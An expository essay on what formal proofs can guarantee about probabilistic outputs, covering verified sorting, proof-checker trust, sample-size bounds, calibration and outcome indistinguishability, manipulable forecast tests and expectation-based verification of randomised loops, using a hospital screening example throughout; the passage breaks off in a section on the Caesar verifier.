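# What proofs can guarantee about outputs that are only probably correct

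## What a proof certifies and where chance enters

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a system meets its specification, a requirement written in a formal language. The system is usually a program, a circuit or a protocol. Testing checks a program's results on only some inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification admits, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have verified a C compiler, an operating system kernel and compression software this way, at least in large part.

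The outputs of such systems are plainly right or wrong. A diagnosis or a weather forecast, however, can turn out wrong even when the data were good, the program had no bugs and everyone followed the procedure. Proofs can still cover such outputs, but they usually establish a statement about probabilities, and they rest on premises about probabilities, such as that a coin is fair or that next year's patients will resemble last year's. A premise is a condition that a proof assumes without proving it. Proofs that involve no chance also rest on premises, and the role of premises is easiest to see in those proofs.

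### Sorting a list

A specification of sorting needs two conditions, which *Loop invariants* (2012) sets out in formal notation. The output must be a permutation of the input, with each element occurring as many times as before, and it must be in increasing order. Without the first condition, a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would pass.

Merge sort is one way to meet both conditions. The program cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front elements and taking the one that should come first. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, and its *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas* contains proofs of both conditions for merge sort. The permutation result holds for any comparison function, but the ordering result requires the comparison to be transitive (if a may precede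 b and b may precede c, then a may precede c) and total (of any two elements, at least one may precede the other).

The merge step relies on both premises, transitivity and totality. Suppose the two halves are already sorted, with a at the front of one and b at the front of the other. If the comparison lets a precede b, the program outputs a. This is safe because a may precede everything left in its own sorted half, and b may precede everything left in the other half, so by transitivity a may precede all of that too. If the comparison does not let a precede b, the program outputs b, and totality guarantees that b may precede a. The same argument applies at each later step of the merge, and induction on the length of the list then proves that the program's final output is sorted.

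Suppose a hospital sorts its patients by urgency, and each comparison is a majority vote of three nurses. The majorities can put Ana before Ben, Ben before Carl, and Carl before Ana. The program will still run and return all three patients, but no order puts every patient ahead of everyone they should precede. Lean's theorem is still true, but it does not apply because one of its premises, transitivity, is false. The library *Coq.Sorting.Mergesort* in Rocq, another proof assistant, requires only totality. According to a comment in the library, without transitivity one can prove only a local kind of sortedness, in which each element stands correctly relative to its neighbour. The list Ana, Ben, Carl is sorted in that sense, even though Carl should precede Ana.

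A formal proof shows that if its premises hold, so does its conclusion. As Coretto (2026) writes in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, what a proof assistant certifies "is a conditional". Some premises can themselves be proved. A proof that a sorting program is correct needs the comparison to be transitive and total, and for the usual comparison on whole numbers, one can prove this in the same proof assistant, so nothing about the comparison has to be assumed. But nobody can prove in Lean that next year's patients will resemble last year's, so a proof that relies on this premise has to assume it.

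### The checker and the machine

A formal proof can be megabytes long and no human will read it all, so confidence in it depends on the checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes two designs. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant stores the whole proof in elementary steps, and a sceptic can write a small independent program to check them. The stored proof is then a certificate, data that lets a simple checker confirm a result without repeating the search for it. In the LCF architecture, the proof assistant discards the steps, but only a small core of its code, the kernel, can create theorems. Bugs in the rest of the software can stop it from finding a proof but cannot make it accept an invalid one.

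A kernel can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even a false one. Exploiting it took deliberate trickery, so it casts little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's manual recommends checking with several independently written kernels. Even then, according to the manual, one has to assume, among other things, that the checkers don't all share a bug and that no one made a mistake in stating the theorem. Paulson worries more about the second assumption, because if the definitions or the theorem statement are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing", even if the kernel works correctly.

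Other premises concern the machine. seL4 is an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code, and its developers publish a list of what they took for granted. The list, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts. It also includes a premise the developers know to be false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow, but the model leaves out timing. They conclude that the proof holds for the channels in the model. This is a narrower claim than "secrets do not leak", and a reader could easily miss the difference.

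Experience suggests that faults cluster outside the proved part. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of a standard compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any data of less than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes setting another AI agent to attack the code. Over 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found a crash in the archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on.

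The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this gap makes program verification impossible in principle, because a proof concerns a mathematical object and a running program is a physical one. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models and then check the predictions. Paulson's reply seems right for a computer chip, whose model people have checked over a huge number of runs. It is much less clear whether it carries over to a model of who will walk into a hospital next year.

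### Four places where chance enters

Suppose a hospital system flags patients for a disease, and 1% of the patients it screens have the disease (the prevalence). The test flags 90% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity). Chance can enter such a system in four places, and the designer has a different degree of control over each.

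The program may make random choices itself. Suppose it picks one in twenty of the cleared patients at random for a second look. The designer chose to use randomness here, set the odds, and can change them. The proof's premise is that the random number generator works properly. This is a premise about a component, much like seL4's premises about hardware.

The surroundings behave randomly as well. Patients arrive in bursts, the laboratory's analyser breaks down, a doctor answers an alert late. The designer can buy a second analyser but cannot decree when the first one fails. To prove anything, someone has to write a model that gives each such event a probability, and the proof is then about the model. (Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world, depends on this step.)

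Chance also enters through the sample. In a real hospital, someone would have estimated the 90% and the 95% from past patients, and a different set of patients would have given somewhat different figures. The designer chooses how many patients to include and, within limits, how to select them, and can calculate in advance how much chance variation will remain.

Finally, an individual patient flagged by a test either has the disease or does not. Records of other patients, or a second test that can also err, can make the probability estimate more accurate but cannot settle the answer. The designer controls the form of the output, which can be a yes or no, a probability, a list of possible diagnoses, or a referral to a doctor.

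### From independent cases to a number

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A screened patient has four possible outcomes: sick and flagged (0.009), sick and missed (0.001), healthy and flagged (0.0495), and healthy and cleared (0.9405). The expectation of a quantity is the average of its values, weighted by their probabilities. If an error scores 1 and a correct result scores 0, the expected score is 0.001 + 0.0495 = 0.0505, so the system errs on 5.05% of patients.

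With many patients, one also needs a premise about how they relate to each other. The usual premise is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each patient is drawn separately from the same distribution. A weaker premise is that they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that i.i.d. data are always exchangeable. Exchangeable data also have identical distributions, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that they need not be independent. Suppose a drawer holds one sick patient's record and one healthy patient's record, and someone takes them out in random order. Swapping first and second doesn't change the probabilities, even though the first record determines the second.

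*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes another way to get exchangeable data, which is to average several distributions that each make the data independent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two hospitals supplies all the records, and the system errs on 2% of patients at one hospital and 8% at the other. The records are exchangeable because their order carries no information. They are not independent, because a run of early errors makes it more likely that all the records come from the hospital with the higher error rate.

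Hoeffding's inequality shows what independence is worth. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives it for sums of independent bounded quantities. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, with average $\bar X$, it becomes

$$P\big(|\bar X - E[\bar X]| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $E[\bar X]$ is the expectation of the average and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. To keep the right-hand side at or below some small $\delta$, one needs

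$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate its error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and dividing $\ln 40 \approx 3.689$ by 0.0002 gives just over 18,444, so 18,445 independent cases are enough. Halving the tolerance to 0.005 quadruples the number to 73,778, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it only to 26,492. The formula doesn't depend on the disease or the program, so it works equally well for a program that nobody understands. However, only relevant cases count. To estimate the sensitivity to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the hospital needs 18,445 patients who have the disease, and at 1% prevalence it would have to screen about 1.8 million people to find them.

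The confidence level, here 95%, describes the procedure. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals it computed would contain the true error rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against reading the 95% as the chance that a particular interval is right. It adds that even the long-run figure depends on all the assumptions behind the calculation. The misreading of the 95% persists, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* quotes researchers who offered a version of it as the correct answer.

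*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound if it reaches its stated confidence level whatever the true rate is. Hoeffding's bound is sound. The textbook interval based on the bell curve would require only about 9,604 cases in the hospital's problem, but it is not sound. Budde and colleagues computed its actual confidence level with 50 samples at a nominal 90%, and it fell below 90% for many true rates. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is also sound and needs fewer cases than Hoeffding's bound, so the 18,445 cases that Hoeffding's bound requires are enough but not the minimum.

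All of this requires the cases to be independent. If 18,450 records turn out to be 1,845 patients entered ten times each, the effective sample is 1,845 and the margin is about 0.032 instead of 0.01. The example of the two hospitals is worse, because the expected error rate is 5% but the observed average settles near 2% or near 8%, however many records are added. Exchangeability is therefore too weak for Hoeffding's inequality, though it is enough for some guarantees about the next single case. The inequality doesn't require the cases to be identically distributed, but if they aren't, the hospital is estimating an average over different kinds of patient and has no basis for applying that average to the next patient.

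### What one might want proved about the hospital system

"The system is correct" could mean any of the following.

- The program flags a patient exactly when the test reading exceeds the threshold in the specification. This is a claim of the same kind as the one about sorting.
- The program picks each cleared patient for a second look with probability exactly 1/20, whatever the patient's record contains.
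- In a stated model of arrivals, breakdowns and staffing, a flagged patient waits more than two days for a confirming test with probability below 1%.
- The true error rate lies within 0.01 of the rate measured on past patients, with 95% confidence.
- If the system outputs a set of possible diagnoses, the set contains the true one for at least 95% of patients.
- Of the patients to whom the system gives a 30% chance of disease, 30% have it.
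- The accuracy that the hospital reports to a regulator belongs to the model it really runs, even though the regulator may not look inside that model.
- The patient flagged this morning has the disease.

A proof of one of these may not settle the others, and some would make poor specifications on their own. A program that flagged nobody would have an error rate of 1%, much lower than the 5.05% of the system described here, but it would miss every sick patient. No valid proof can establish the last item from the example's premises, because they could all be true and this patient could still be healthy.

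## What it means for a single diagnosis or forecast to be correct

No proof can establish that a particular patient has a disease, so a hospital might settle for a proof that the patient's forecast, say a 30% chance of disease, is correct. It isn't obvious what "correct" would mean here, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the patient turns out to have the disease, the 30% forecast may still have been right, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, and a healthy patient wouldn't prove it right either.

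A checker can tell whether a single sorted list meets its specification. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that prediction has no comparable notion of correctness. Nobody observes $p^*(x)$, the true probability that a patient with record $x$ has the disease, which would be the natural standard for a forecast. The hospital observes only whether each patient had the disease. A specification can therefore be tested against data only if it concerns many forecasts at once, or the method that produced them.

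### The reference class problem

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which gave people with a mutation in either of two genes a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70. That figure describes a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to read it as her own risk.

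What it means for a single diagnosis or forecast to be correct depends partly on what a probability is. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of trials in which an event would occur if the trials were repeated forever under identical conditions, so it describes a group of trials rather than any single one. On the personal view, it is the confidence that a particular person, given the information they have, would back with a bet. On the propensity view, it is a physical tendency of the individual coin or patient, but the view includes little about how to measure that tendency except through frequencies.

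Whichever view one takes, the data come from groups, and each person belongs to many of them. One of Dawid's examples is Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and half of the other students fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable estimates of Karl's risk of failing, and they differ because they use different information. This is the reference class problem. Using everything known about Karl doesn't solve it, because fewer people match a more detailed description, and eventually only Karl is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency settles to a stable value before that point, and concludes that objective individual risks do not exist.

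### Two calibrated forecasts for one patient

Suppose half of a hospital's patients carry a certain gene variant, and 60% of the carriers and 20% of the others relapse within a year. A flat model does not use the gene and assigns every patient a 40% chance of relapse. A split model assigns carriers a 60% chance and everyone else a 20% chance.

A model $p$ is calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

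$$E[y \mid p(x)=v]=v,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient relapses and 0 otherwise. Both models are calibrated. Of all the patients, 40% relapse, which matches the flat model, and the split model matches the rate in each half. Yet Maria, who carries the variant, gets 40% from one model and 60% from the other. The numbers don't contradict each other, because one is an average over all patients and the other an average over carriers.

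Calibration alone is therefore a poor specification, as increasing order alone was for sorting, because a model can satisfy it while ignoring every patient's record. If a drug is worth its side effects only above a 50% risk of relapse, doctors using the flat model will treat nobody, while those using the split model will treat half the patients.

The models do differ in their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The flat model scores 0.24 and the split one 0.20, and lower is better. Foster and Hart (2023) give a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and the other always announces 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Gopalan and Hu note, however, that a model's high score does not show whether relapses really are unpredictable or follow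 a pattern too complicated for the model.

Calibration is still useful. Suppose someone assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and a loss of 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without one. If they know the true probability of rain, they do best by carrying the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu point out that the same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast.

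### Calibration within groups, and outcome indistinguishability

An obvious fix is to require calibration within each group on a list as well as overall, which computer scientists call multicalibration. If carriers are on the list, the flat model fails, because among the carriers to whom it gives a 40% chance of relapse, 60% relapse.

The strongest version Dawid considers requires forecasts to match frequencies in every subset that can be picked out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet this standard, their forecasts must converge as the sequence grows. This comes close to defining individual risk, but only in the limit, because the forecasts would still meet the standard if the numbers were changed for any finite set of patients, Maria included. No forecasting system can meet it on every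 sequence, and anyone who obtains more information will need different numbers.

A more practical approach is to name the tests that a model has to survive. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a model $\tilde p$ that forecasts survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. Either the outcomes are the real ones, $o^*_i$, or someone has generated them from the model by tossing, for each patient $i$, a coin that lands heads with probability $\tilde p_i$, which gives $\tilde o_i$. A distinguisher $A$ is an algorithm that looks at a file and answers 1 or 0. The model is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of distinguishers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every $A$ in the class satisfies

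$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In words, no test in the class answers 1 noticeably more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones, or noticeably less often.

One distinguisher answers 1 when the patient is a carrier who relapsed. It answers 1 for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of patients on real data and for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% on outcomes simulated from the flat model. The gap is 0.10, so the flat model fails for any tolerance below 0.10. A distinguisher that depends only on whether the patient relapsed answers 1 for 40% of patients in both cases, so it does not detect the difference.

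How much a model must withstand also depends on what the board may see. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access:

- the files and outcomes only;
- the model's forecast for each patient in the files as well;
- permission to query the model about any patient, including invented ones;
- the model's code.

When the distinguishers see the forecasts, indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. When they don't, it corresponds to the weaker condition that the average forecast in each group is right. In both cases, a model of modest size always exists, however complicated the real process is. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the distinguishers and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the distinguishers can also query the model, the known constructions are far larger, and some such growth is unavoidable under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty. Dwork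 and colleagues take this as a reason to let auditors of courtroom risk tools query the tool itself instead of showing them only its past forecasts.

None of this recovers $p^*$. Suppose half of the patients are already certain to relapse and the other half certain not to, but no feasible computation can use their records to tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every feasible test of this kind, although each patient's true probability is 0 or 1.

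### Reconciling two models

If two hospitals share the same data and one gives Maria 40% while the other gives her 60%, it may look as though they can only agree to differ. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that they need not, at least for most patients. Their procedure takes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the gap between two forecasts and a share $\alpha$ of patients on whom a larger gap is acceptable. While the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\alpha$ of patients, it repeats these steps:

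1. Divide the disputed patients into those to whom the first model gives the higher forecast and those to whom it gives the lower one. At least one of these groups contains $\alpha/2$ or more of all patients.
2. Measure how often the event occurs in that group. The two models' average forecasts there are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the measured rate must be at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of them. The data have refuted that model.
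3. Add a single correction $\Delta$ to all of the refuted model's forecasts in the group, so that their average matches the measured rate. If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of all patients, this lowers the model's Brier score by $\mu\Delta^2$.

(When more than one refutation is available, the procedure uses the one that improves the score most.)

The flat and split models disagree about everyone. The flat model forecasts 40% for non-carriers, but their measured rate is 20%, so the procedure subtracts 0.2 from the flat model's forecasts for them, which lowers its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.22. In the next round, the procedure adds 0.2 to its forecasts for carriers, the score falls to 0.20, and the models agree. In general, allowing for some rounding of the corrections, each round lowers one of the two models' scores by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/16$. Brier scores cannot go below zero,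 so the process must stop after at most $16/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ times the sum of the two initial scores. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is 7,040 rounds for this example, although only two were needed.

The number of cases required grows roughly as $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, regardless of how complicated the models are. The cases must be i.i.d., and neither hospital can have used them to train its model.

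The theorem guarantees only agreement, and forecasts can agree while still far from the truth. If both hospitals had started with the flat model, the procedure would have stopped at once and Maria's forecast would have stayed at 40%. Roth and colleagues give a case where no procedure could do better. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God chose the rainy days at random before the beginning of time, so that each day's true probability is 0 or 1. No record of rainfall could distinguish these two possibilities.

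They also discuss Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast favours Kasey, which is practical for a hospital because such cases are few. That policy seems sensible, but it doesn't settle what Kasey's probability is.

### What one person's score means

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that the reference class problem returns when writers on algorithmic fairness say, as they often do, that a given risk score means the same thing whoever receives it if the scores are calibrated within racial groups. In Hu's invented example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% risk. The scores are calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex.

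| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Emily belongs to all four groups. Even the last figure, which uses the most information, could change with the next fact about her. Requiring calibration in every possible group doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement. If a model makes any errors, the people on whom it errs form a group in which it is miscalibrated. Hu allows that multicalibration can improve a model, but it determines what Emily's score means only if someone has already worked out which group is the right one for her.

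Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts that the data do not single out one number but denies that this is a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. Even the standard odds at roulette come from such a method, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than those odds. Jolie was right to call 87% her risk, provided she understood that another method might have given a different figure.

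For Höltgen, a method is useful when its forecasts over some finite set of events add up to the number of events that occur, $\sum p_i=\sum y_i$. If this holds for each set of events whose outcomes matter equally to someone, that person can predict the total benefit of following a policy. So one should pick a method that is likely to be calibrated in this sense on the sets that matter for the decision. Past calibration is evidence that a method will be. If a method's forecasts are too low by 0.2 on average over a large population, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. But this is evidence about future cases only if past and future cases come from the same population and the sampling is unbiased.

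The reply works well for a hospital, which makes thousands of similar decisions and cares about the totals. It helps Emily less. Höltgen concedes that when someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, we can't assume calibration on so small a set, and a good record gives only some reason to trust the number. Hu's narrower point, that calibration by race does not determine what Emily's 8 means, also still holds, and Höltgen's account gives no reason to think that it should determine this.

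### Passing a test without knowing anything

A good record does not necessarily show that a forecaster knows anything. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a weak test that compares the average forecast of rain with the share of rainy days. To pass it, a forecaster can keep a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The forecast is 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative, and 0% when it is positive. The total never gets further than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency, whatever the weather.

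Full calibration is harder to fake, because the observed frequency has to match the forecast separately for each forecast value. Any deterministic forecasting rule fails on the sequence of weather in which it rains after every forecast below 50% and after no other. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomise can bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired on any sequence.

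This guarantees calibration with no distributional assumption, provided that the outcome does not depend on the forecast that the forecaster happens to draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the guarantee fails if the forecast becomes public before someone who controls the event decides what to do. This condition often fails in hospitals, since a doctor who sees a high forecast may treat the patient and so prevent the event. Even where the guarantee holds, it may be of little use to any one patient. Höltgen notes that such algorithms often forecast little more than the overall frequency.

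Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to a broad class of tests. Alice is testing Bob, who claims to know the probabilities behind a sequence of events. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Whatever process generates the data, Alice's test rejects a correct theory with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- The test is future-independent, meaning that a decision to reject Bob uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts he actually made along the way.
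- Bob knows the test, or at least the odds with which Alice chooses among several tests.

Under these conditions, for any $\delta>0$, a Bob who knows nothing can choose his theory at random so that he passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every possible sequence. If the test wrongly rejects the truth 5% of the time, he can pass almost 95% of the time, and more data will not help Alice. The theorem covers calibration tests, including those that check many subsequences, and tests based on likelihood.

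The proof uses a game in which Nature picks the sequence and Bob picks a theory. If Bob knew the odds Nature was using, he could report them and pass the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A minimax theorem then implies that some single randomised strategy does almost as well against every sequence. The proof shows that a cheating strategy exists but not how to compute one, so for complicated tests the threat may be more theoretical than practical.

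Alice has several ways to keep Bob from being sure of passing her test when he doesn't know the truth. She could require him to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after events that never happen. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing. Alice could also assume more about the data. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test with the same two properties for exchangeable data. It uses only the forecasts Bob actually makes, but it needs an infinite sequence. With any finite amount of data, Bob can still cheat, even if everyone knows that the data are exchangeable. Alice can also keep her test secret, since no single strategy passes every test, or exploit limits on how much Bob can compute.

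The most practical solution is probably to compare forecasters with each other. If one expert repeatedly forecasts 40% and another 60% for the same patients, they cannot both be right about the rate in that group, and data can show which is wrong. Freezing the model before the test also helps, because a frozen model that uses only the patient's record cannot adjust its forecasts to earlier outcomes, as a forecaster that cheats by keeping a running total does.

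### What remains to specify

Suppose a model gives Maria a 60% chance of relapse. Several specifications of correctness are still usable for a forecast like this. Another kind uses a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single number, and guarantees that the set contains the true diagnosis for a stated share of patients.

| Specification | What it says about Maria | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
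| Calibration over all patients | She is one of the patients given 60%, and 60% of them relapse | Future patients follow the same law as those in the data |
| Calibration within listed groups | The same holds among the patients given 60% in each listed group she belongs to, but perhaps not in other groups | The same, with enough cases in each group |
| Outcome indistinguishability | No test on the list can refute the model that gave her 60%, though other models might also survive | The same, with a stated list of tests and level of access |
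| Agreement after reconciliation | The rival model's forecast for her is within $\varepsilon$ of 60%, unless she is among the few disputed cases | Fresh i.i.d. data that both sides accept |
| Calibration on any sequence | In the long run, about 60% of the forecasts of 60% come true, but hers may use no information about her | Random forecasts that cannot influence the outcomes |

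## Proving properties of programs that use randomness

Programs that make their own random choices are the easiest to start with because their code specifies the odds. One example is the hospital program that should pick each cleared patient for a second look with probability exactly 1/20.

### Working backwards through a program

A standard method for verifying ordinary programs, due to Edsger Dijkstra, starts with the condition that should hold at the end and works backwards to find what must have held before each line. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for programs with random choices, which replaces the condition with a function that assigns a number to each program state (the current values of all the variables). Given a program $C$ and a function $X$ of the final state, the weakest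 pre-expectation $\mathrm{wp}[C](X)$ gives, for each starting state, the expected value of $X$ when $C$ has finished. If $X$ is 1 in the states that meet some condition and 0 in all others, this expected value is the probability that $C$ finishes in a state that meets the condition.

For programs without loops, the rules are mechanical:

- For an assignment $x := t$, replace $x$ by $t$ wherever it occurs in $X$.
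- For a coin flip that runs $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise, take $p\cdot\mathrm{wp}[A](X)+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{wp}[B](X)$.
- For $A$ followed by $B$, compute $\mathrm{wp}[B](X)$ first and then apply $\mathrm{wp}[A]$ to the result.
- For an "if", use the result for whichever branch the state selects.

Suppose the hospital program sets a variable *look* to 1 with probability 1/20 and to 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be 1 if *look* is 1 when the program ends, and 0 if not. Substituting each assignment into $X$ gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the coin-flip rule gives 1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × 0 = 1/20. No variable is left in the result, so the probability is 1/20 whatever the patient's record contains, as the specification required.

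A backward proof can also show that one of its premises is unnecessary. Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025), in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, consider a network in which a fair coin sends each packet through one of two relays. One relay never loses a packet, the other loses 0.05% of them, and the specification requires delivery with probability at least 99%. The rules give a delivery probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9995 = 0.99975. But each route meets the 99% target by itself, so the proof works even if an adversary picks the relay, and doesn't require the assumption that the coin is fair.

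### Loops and Park induction

A loop may run any number of times, so a fixed number of backward steps may not cover every run. For a loop and a final quantity $X$, define an operation $\Phi$ on functions of the state. In states where the loop has stopped, $\Phi(Y)$ equals $X$. In states where it continues, $\Phi(Y)$ equals $\mathrm{wp}[\text{body}](Y)$, the expected value of $Y$ after one more pass through the loop's body. The loop's pre-expectation is the limit of the sequence $0, \Phi(0), \Phi(\Phi(0)), \dots$, in which each step adds the runs that need one more pass.

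Computing that limit can be hard, but proving an upper bound on it needs only one pass. The rule is Park induction: if some function $I$ satisfies

$$\Phi(I)\le I$$

in every state, then $\mathrm{wp}[\text{loop}](X)\le I$. To see why, start from $0\le I$. The operation $\Phi$ preserves order, so $\Phi(0)\le\Phi(I)\le I$, and the same step shows that every later term of the sequence is at most $I$ too. The limit therefore can't exceed $I$ either. A function with this property is an invariant of the loop.

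Take a program that flips a fair coin until it lands tails, adding 1 to $c$ for each head. On average there is one head before the first tail, so a loop that starts with count $c$ should finish with $c+1$ on average. The obvious candidate for an invariant is $c+1$, and it fails. After one flip, the program has either counted another head, where the candidate's value is $c+2$, or stopped with the count unchanged, where its value is still $c+1$. The average is

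$$0.5(c+2)+0.5(c+1)=c+1.5,$$

which is more than $c+1$. The bound itself is true. What went wrong is that the candidate promises one more head even after the loop has stopped.

So let $I$ be $c+1$ while the loop is running and $c$ once it has stopped. From a running state, the average of $I$ after one iteration is $0.5(c+2)+0.5c=c+1$, which equals the current $I$. From a stopped state, both values are $c$. This $I$ is therefore a valid invariant, and it proves that a loop starting from zero counts at most one head on average.

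A stronger rule, k-induction, can make this repair automatically. After the first failed check, it replaces the candidate $I$ with the smaller of $I$ and $\Phi(I)$ in each state and repeats the check. Here $\Phi(c+1)$ is $c+1.5$ while the program is running and $c$ once it has stopped, so taking the smaller value gives the invariant that worked. Basgöze and colleagues use a version of this loop, with costs instead of heads, as their example of a bound that takes two rounds to prove.

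The condition $\Phi(J)\le J$ proves an upper bound, but the reverse, $J\le\Phi(J)$, is not enough to prove a lower bound. Suppose a loop flips a fair coin, adds one to $c$ for each head and stops at the first tail. Let $J$ be $c+1+2^c$ while the loop runs and $c$ once it has stopped. From a running state, the average of $J$ after one flip is $0.5(c+2+2^{c+1})+0.5c=c+1+2^c$, so $\Phi(J)=J$ everywhere. If $J\le\Phi(J)$ were enough for a lower bound, a loop starting from zero would count at least two heads on average, but the true average is one. The extra $2^c$ doubles with each head while the chance of getting that far halves, so its contribution to the average never shrinks, even though $J$ no longer includes it once the loop stops.

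### The Caesar verifier

Caesar is an open-source tool that automates this kind of proof. The user writes the program, the bound to check, and a proof rule for each loop, usually with an invariant (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, *Caesar*, 2026). Caesar works backwards through the program to produce a formula that compares two expected values, then passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values violating it. The result is a successful verification, a counterexample or "unknown". For some programs, Caesar can instead use the Storm model checker to compute the expected value. If the user gives the coin loop the invariant $c+1$, Caesar warns that the invariant might not be inductive and marks the line in the editor.

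Which rules are sound depends on the goal. What follows applies to expected values in the sense used so far, where runs that never stop contribute nothing.

| Goal | The rule must | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an upper bound | overestimate the true value | Park induction, k-induction |
| Refute an upper bound | underestimate it | unrolling the loop a fixed number of times |
| Prove a lower bound | underestimate it | unrolling, ω-invariants, optional stopping |
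| Refute a lower bound | overestimate it | Park induction, k-induction |

An ω-invariant is a sequence of bounds, one for each number of passes through the loop. The optional stopping rule adds conditions on how long the loop runs and how much the invariant can change in one pass, which exclude the $2^c$ example. In a variant of the calculus that counts a run that never stops as a success, Park induction instead proves lower bounds and unrolling proves upper bounds. Users can easily confuse the two cases, so Caesar warns them about unsound combinations.

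One of its examples is a protocol that sends a file in $n$ packets over a noisy channel, trying each packet up to $m$ times. If each attempt fails with probability 1%, the file fails to arrive with probability at most

$$1-(1-0.01^{m})^{n}.$$

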